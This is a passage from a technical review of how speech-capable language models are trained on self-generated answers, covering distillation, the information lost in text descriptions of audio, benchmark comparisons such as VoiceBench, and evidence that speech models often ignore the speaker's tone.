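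Distillation also helps when developers train the language model itself on speech. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) found that these models forgot more of their original text behaviour with plain next-token training than with training that included distillation.

### When a stronger teacher wins

A weak model's own answers contain its errors, and for some problems it may have no correct answer. Even with 32 attempts per problem, Llama 3 8B produced usable solutions to only 57% of Wu and colleagues' Python training problems, and the problems it failed to solve were probably the hardest. Wrong answers did surprisingly little damage, however. With Gemma 2 2B, changing the share of correct self-written answers from none to all barely affected any of the five test scores. But none of these versions beat the untuned model at Python, so the model had learned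 nothing useful about the task from its own answers.

A model also has to be good enough to benefit from extra context. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried self-distillation on science questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than with ordinary tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and the 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better. The method also passes on the teacher's quirks. Some students began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when they had been given no text, so the researchers had to exclude the first few tokens of each answer from the loss.

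A stronger teacher is most useful when it scores the student's answers instead of writing them. Ye and colleagues used a frozen Qwen3-8B, with its own lessons in its prompt, to score the maths answers of smaller Qwen3 models, and the smaller models improved. Putting the same lessons directly into the smaller models' prompts could make them worse. Freezing the teacher also helped, with success on Sokoban at 53.9%, compared with 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student.

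Using a teacher model's answers can improve quality, but those answers are less familiar to the model being extended. In text-only tuning, the gain in quality can outweigh the loss of familiarity, as it did when InstructGPT rewrote the Self-Instruct answers, because training can update the weights with information from the teacher's answers.

A speech adapter has less to gain from training answers written by a stronger model, since it can't add knowledge to the frozen language model and can learn even from that model's poor answers. The results with the larger Llama suggest that answers from a closely related model can improve a speech model's use of the audio while making it slightly worse at following format instructions. When the other model is unrelated, the evidence favours using the frozen model's own answers.

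## What self-generated answers leave out

Even when the frozen model writes the training answers, the adapter learns only what affects those answers. The model writes them from a text description of the recording, so the adapter can't learn details that the description omits or that the answers don't reflect. Because the model's weights never change, the speech model keeps the frozen model's weaknesses along with its abilities.

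### What the description contains

Call the recording *X*, its description *D* and the answer *Y*. Since the frozen model sees only the description, a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;D) \le H(D)$$

where *I* is the information two variables share and *H*(*D*) is the information in the description. One of seven emotion labels, for example, adds at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A speaker labelled "sad" could sound bored, bitter or close to tears, and the training answer would be the same. The adapter may still pass on some of that difference as a by-product, but the loss doesn't reward it.

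Some labels are also scarce. The second stage of AzeroS used 3,548 hours of speech. Nearly all of it had gender labels and about 1,300 hours had age labels, but only about 70 hours had emotion labels. Shao and colleagues rebalanced the datasets, so emotional speech probably made up a larger share of the training than of the hours. Much of that speech is acted, including scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. Automatic speech recognition transcribed more than half of the 3,548 hours, so its errors went into the descriptions too.

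DeSTA2.5-Audio's weakest results show what happens when the labels lack the information a task needs. On Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2, it beat a cascade in 14 areas but trailed it on voice and hearing disorders, phonetics, and judging audio quality. Lu and colleagues describe the shortfalls as marginal, but even a small one on voice disorders matters, because the cascade works from a transcript, which contains very little evidence of them.

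Richer descriptions are the obvious remedy. DeSTA2.5-Audio's descriptions covered far more kinds of sound than those of its predecessor, DeSTA2. Between the two models, scores on a smaller set of 48 tasks rose from 43.14% to 63.71% for tasks about paralinguistic information and from 42.50% to 56.10% for tasks about the speaker's identity. The descriptions can't explain all of this improvement, because DeSTA2.5-Audio was also trained on about 45 times as much audio and with thousands of prompts instead of one.

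Lu and colleagues acknowledge that text can't capture every nuance of a sound. One of their baselines, in which DeSTA2.5-Audio wrote a detailed caption for each clip and Llama received the caption and a transcript, gives some idea of the loss. Llama scored 60.97% on the 48 tasks, compared with 69.53% for DeSTA2.5-Audio. The adapter's vectors evidently conveyed details that the captions left out. A longer caption might have included some of those details, though, so the result doesn't prove that words couldn't express them. For future work, Lu and colleagues suggest training on audio targets and on human preferences.

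### What the answer mentions

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be happy or sad, and their words don't indicate which. The frozen model receives the correct label, and its answer includes the name of the emotion with probability *q*. Otherwise its answer is the same for both emotions.

If the adapter passes on the emotion, the language model can predict the emotion word with certainty. If it doesn't, the best available guess gives each word a probability of one half, which costs ln 2 whenever the answer names an emotion. The average extra loss per example is

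$$\Delta L = q \ln 2$$

measured in nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. When every answer names the emotion, the penalty is 0.693. When one answer in ten does, it is 0.069, and when none does, there is no penalty at all.

These numbers are small compared with the rest of the loss. In Lu and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5's own answers have a perplexity of 1.27, or about 0.24 nats per token, so a 200-token answer has a loss of about 48 nats even when the model reads the description. At *q* = 0.1, ignoring emotion would add about 0.14% to that loss. With enough data, an adapter could still learn from such a weak signal, but if it didn't, developers would hardly notice from the training loss.

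Shao and colleagues tested a case like this by changing what Qwen tends to mention. In a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's input), they asked it for natural replies that use the voice labels only when necessary. For the "walk in on us" recording, Qwen then suggested starting a game or greeting the visitors with a big smile, and it no longer stated that the speaker was male or happy.

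The remedy was to keep the system prompt but mix in answers to the instruction "Describe all the information you can hear". With that instruction, Qwen did mention a male voice and a happy tone.

| Test | No system prompt | Conversational prompt | Conversational prompt, descriptions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench, overall | 72.27 | 70.85 | 71.42 |
| Science questions, OBQA (%) | 70.33 | 65.27 | 67.69 |
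| Harmful requests refused (%) | 99.04 | 96.92 | 98.46 |
| Reasoning problems, BBH (%) | 55.80 | 57.80 | 55.20 |
| Factual questions, SD-QA (%) | 59.13 | 58.77 | 58.23 |
| Open questions, CommonEval (1–5) | 4.08 | 4.01 | 4.14 |
| Open questions, WildVoice (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Speaker's intent, AIR-Bench (%) | 86.10 | 88.30 | 87.50 |

Shao and colleagues also report that the conversational prompt made the model worse at recognising age. Mixing in descriptions recovered only 0.57 of the 1.42 points lost on VoiceBench, although they say it repairs the damage. It recovered about half of the loss on science questions and most of the loss on refusals, but the reasoning score fell below where it started.

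The toy calculation predicts the lower age score. The fall on science questions is harder to explain this way, because those questions depend on the words. The adapter for words is normally frozen in AzeroS's second stage, and if it was frozen here too, it can't have started dropping words. A change in answering style seems at least as likely an explanation. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained on the conversational answers replied briefly and informally even without the system prompt, so the adapter must have learned a way of answering as well as information about the voice.

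### The frozen model as a ceiling

AzeroS's upper limit on VoiceBench, Qwen's score on the typed questions, depends heavily on punctuation.

| VoiceBench test | Typed, full punctuation | Typed, special punctuation removed | Whisper + Qwen | AzeroS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 82.69 | 77.52 | 76.05 | 73.13 |
| Reasoning problems, BBH (%) | 80.00 | 56.30 | 52.85 | 56.30 |
| Science questions, OBQA (%) | 84.84 | 74.07 | 78.24 | 72.09 |
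| Exam questions, MMSU (%) | 71.57 | 64.51 | 69.00 | 59.01 |
| Format instructions, IFEval (%) | 70.14 | 66.11 | 63.99 | 61.29 |
| Open questions, WildVoice (1–5) | 4.62 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 3.91 |

Removing punctuation such as colons and quotation marks lowers Qwen's overall score by 5 points, and about half of that drop comes from the reasoning problems. This is likely because the punctuation shows where a quoted sentence or an answer option begins and ends. Without it, the model has to infer the structure of the question as well as the answer.

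AzeroS scores 4 points below the stripped-text score and nearly 10 points below the score with full punctuation. The stripped-text score seems the fairer limit because people don't say quotation marks aloud, but the cascade exceeds it by more than 4 points on both science and exam questions, perhaps because Whisper puts some punctuation back. Speakers also mark quotations and lists with pauses and intonation, so a better adapter might recover some of that structure from the recording.

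AzeroS scores the same as the stripped text on the reasoning problems. It falls furthest behind on WildVoice's open questions, where it scores 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale.

DeSTA2.5-Audio's distance from its own ceiling depends on which of its two VoiceBench scores one uses, Lu and colleagues' 74.52 or Shao and colleagues' 66.04. Most of the difference comes from tests with open answers:

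| VoiceBench test | DeSTA2.5-Audio, reported by Lu and colleagues | DeSTA2.5-Audio, reported by Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, AlpacaEval (1–5) | 4.41 | 3.73 |
| Open questions, CommonEval (1–5) | 3.99 | 2.52 |
| Open questions, WildVoice (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.30 |
| Factual questions, SD-QA (%) | 60.04 | 46.47 |
| Science questions, OBQA (%) | 74.06 | 72.75 |
| Format instructions, IFEval (%) | 66.42 | 65.47 |

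This pattern is consistent with a difference in system prompts. If the model received Lu and colleagues' default prompt, "Focus on the audio clips and instruction", instead of their voice-assistant prompt, it might comment on a spoken question rather than answer it. That would hurt open answers much more than multiple-choice ones. Confirming this would require running the model with both prompts. Shao and colleagues may not have run the model themselves, since their scores for another system, Moshi, are identical to those on the official VoiceBench leaderboard.

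Tests on clean recordings also make speech models look better than they are in noisy conditions. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) added other people's chatter to spoken questions until it was as loud as the speaker. A Whisper cascade's scores fell by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks that can be solved from a transcript alone. The speech models' scores fell by 3.9 to 12.7 points on the two tasks where they dropped most.

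### Mistakes and omissions that become targets

A speech model can get a question wrong because its language model would also get the typed version wrong. To measure this, Billa compared speech models, answer by answer, with cascades that transcribe the speech and pass the text to the same language model. Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama-3.1-8B, agreed closely with its matching cascade. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. For example, both put a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business, when the benchmark's answer was science and technology.

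Not every speech model behaves like this. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade much less often, although its different answers weren't generally better ones.

Training on self-generated answers can also turn a model's misreading into a training target. Llama described the sad woman who says "If not me, then who?" as questioning her identity and purpose, but the sentence is more often a call to take responsibility. Such a misreading does limited harm when it still depends on the words and the tone, as with AudioChatLlama's odd replies to fragments of audiobooks.

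An omission from a description may do more harm. If a description doesn't mention where someone made a recording, Llama may answer a question about the location by saying that it can't tell. That reply then becomes the training answer for a recording in which traffic or an echo might have revealed the location, so the adapter would learn that the recording contains no answer when it does. This may be one reason DeSTA2.5-Audio often answers that it doesn't have enough information on unfamiliar tasks. Lu and colleagues consider this behavior valuable, and it is certainly better than inventing an answer. They attribute it partly to Llama's own tendencies and partly to their training method, but they don't report how many of their 5 million training answers say that the question can't be answered.

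### Whether speech models use tone

A speech model trained on answers that ignore the speaker's tone would respond only to the words. Recent tests have found this behaviour in many speech models, whatever training method their developers used.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used recordings of neutrally worded sentences spoken with different emotions. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 34.9% of the emotions, while random guessing would get 12.5%. Adding a written transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, presumably because the model relied more on the neutral words than on the voice. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model scored above 22.7%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

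Studies of sarcasm suggest the same. *CLASH* (2026) altered recordings to keep either the words or the prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), and Qwen3-Omni detected sarcasm better when the words were kept. The models in *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) labelled almost nothing as sarcastic when they had only the prosody. Adding audio to a transcript helped them catch more sarcasm but also caused more false alarms.

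Models recognise strong emotion more easily than subtle emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models on 353 tasks, each spoken in a neutral and a frustrated voice. Seven of the models recognised acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips. But when the words were neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. The frustration was subtle, and people who heard short excerpts judged the voice correctly only 65.3% of the time. The models were right 48% to 50% of the time on the same excerpts, which is chance. This matters for systems like AzeroS, whose emotion labels come largely from acted speech.

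Luo and colleagues then examined the internal vectors of the two models with public weights. Using vectors from the audio encoders, a simple classifier could pick out the frustrated version of a question in 67% and 69% of pairs. With vectors from the point where the language model starts its answer, accuracy fell to 61% and 54%, the latter no better than chance. Some of the information about frustration had reached the models but was lost before it could affect the answer.

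Billa found something similar in Ultravox. The vectors in the model's last layers still contained information about pitch and loudness, but removing that information lowered its accuracy at recognizing emotions in television dialogue by only 3.1 points.

A model can also detect a tone and not act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) gave four commercial voice systems the role of an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who insists, while crying, that nothing is wrong. All four ended the call in every run. The systems also approved a bank transfer from an audibly frightened customer in 19 of 20 runs, and signed up every volunteer who agreed sarcastically. Yet when asked directly how the speaker sounded, three of the four systems reliably identified the distress, fear and sarcasm.

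Gemini's audio model also missed sarcasm in Liu, Yin and colleagues' *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026). When a user said in a sarcastic voice that what it had done was truly "perfect", the model replied that it was glad the user thought so. Liu and colleagues attributed 43.3% of the model's failures in situational dialogue to neglected vocal cues, though they examined only 67 failures, all in Chinese.

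None of these tests includes BLSP, AzeroS or DeSTA2.5-Audio, so they don't show that self-generated answers cause the neglect of tone. Curated speech instructions don't reliably prevent this neglect. Qwen2-Audio, which had extensive instruction tuning on speech, got 52.8% on Billa's sarcasm test, barely above chance. AzeroS's good AIR-Bench scores show that it can identify a speaker's emotion when asked, but not whether it would change its reply to a crying caller.

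### Training models to respond to tone

Instructions at test time help only sometimes. Bartelds and colleagues told the four systems to pay attention to the caller's voice and not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity. The systems then escalated the frightened customer's transfer in 15 of 20 runs, but the outcome changed in only one of 20 runs with the crying caller. SpeechCombine's developers also had to prompt it to use pitch and energy instead of guessing from the sentence.

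Billa suggests training on pairs of recordings that have the same words but different tones, so that a model can't get the answer from the transcript alone. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to both testing and training. In one pair, a speaker says that the city plans to build a mall near their house, happily in the first recording and angrily in the second. A good reply shares the speaker's excitement in the first case and asks about their concerns in the second. An automatic judge scores the content and tone of each spoken reply from 1 to 5.

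| System | Average score (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Pipeline that ignores tone (Whisper, a GPT model and a speech synthesiser) | 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 |
| Gemini | 3.55 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 |
| Kimi-Audio, tuned on example replies | 3.96 |
| Kimi-Audio, tuned on example replies, then reinforcement learning | 4.38 |
| Pipeline given the correct words and tone in writing | 4.73 |

Most existing speech models score close to the pipeline that ignores tone. A model that gives the same reply to both versions often gets a 5 for one and a 1 for the other, which averages 3. The last row is encouraging for self-generated answers because it shows that a text model can respond well to tone when given a written description of it. But that model is much stronger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in AzeroS and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which may make less use of the same label.

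The example replies are curated task data. A text model wrote them to suit the speaker's tone, a synthesiser turned them into speech, and people selected the expressive ones. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a reward model trained on the automatic judge's scores rated Kimi-Audio's own replies. This stage needed no further examples. Tuning on 20 hours of example replies and then applying reinforcement learning beat tuning on the full 100 hours alone.

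The rise from 2.35 probably overstates how much Kimi-Audio learned about tone. On real recordings it began at 1.27, far below the pipeline that ignores tone, so it must have had some problem besides missing tone. On synthetic speech the gains were smaller but still large, from 2.89 to 4.08 with the example replies and to 4.44 after reinforcement learning. The reward came from a judge much like the one that scored the test, which could inflate the result, but Yang and colleagues report that human ratings agree.

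The same approach improved the judge's tone recognisers. Training them on the same sentences in several tones, rather than a different sentence each time, raised the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.645 to 0.684 for emotion and from 0.669 to 0.703 for sarcasm. The gains for age and gender were smaller.

Kimi-Audio largely kept its VoiceBench performance after two passes through the example replies plus the reinforcement learning, which penalised large departures from its earlier behaviour. But when Yang and colleagues tuned it on the examples for more than ten passes, it began to give short answers even to requests for detail. Adding curated spoken questions lowered the scores of Zhou and colleagues' sound model on sound and music.
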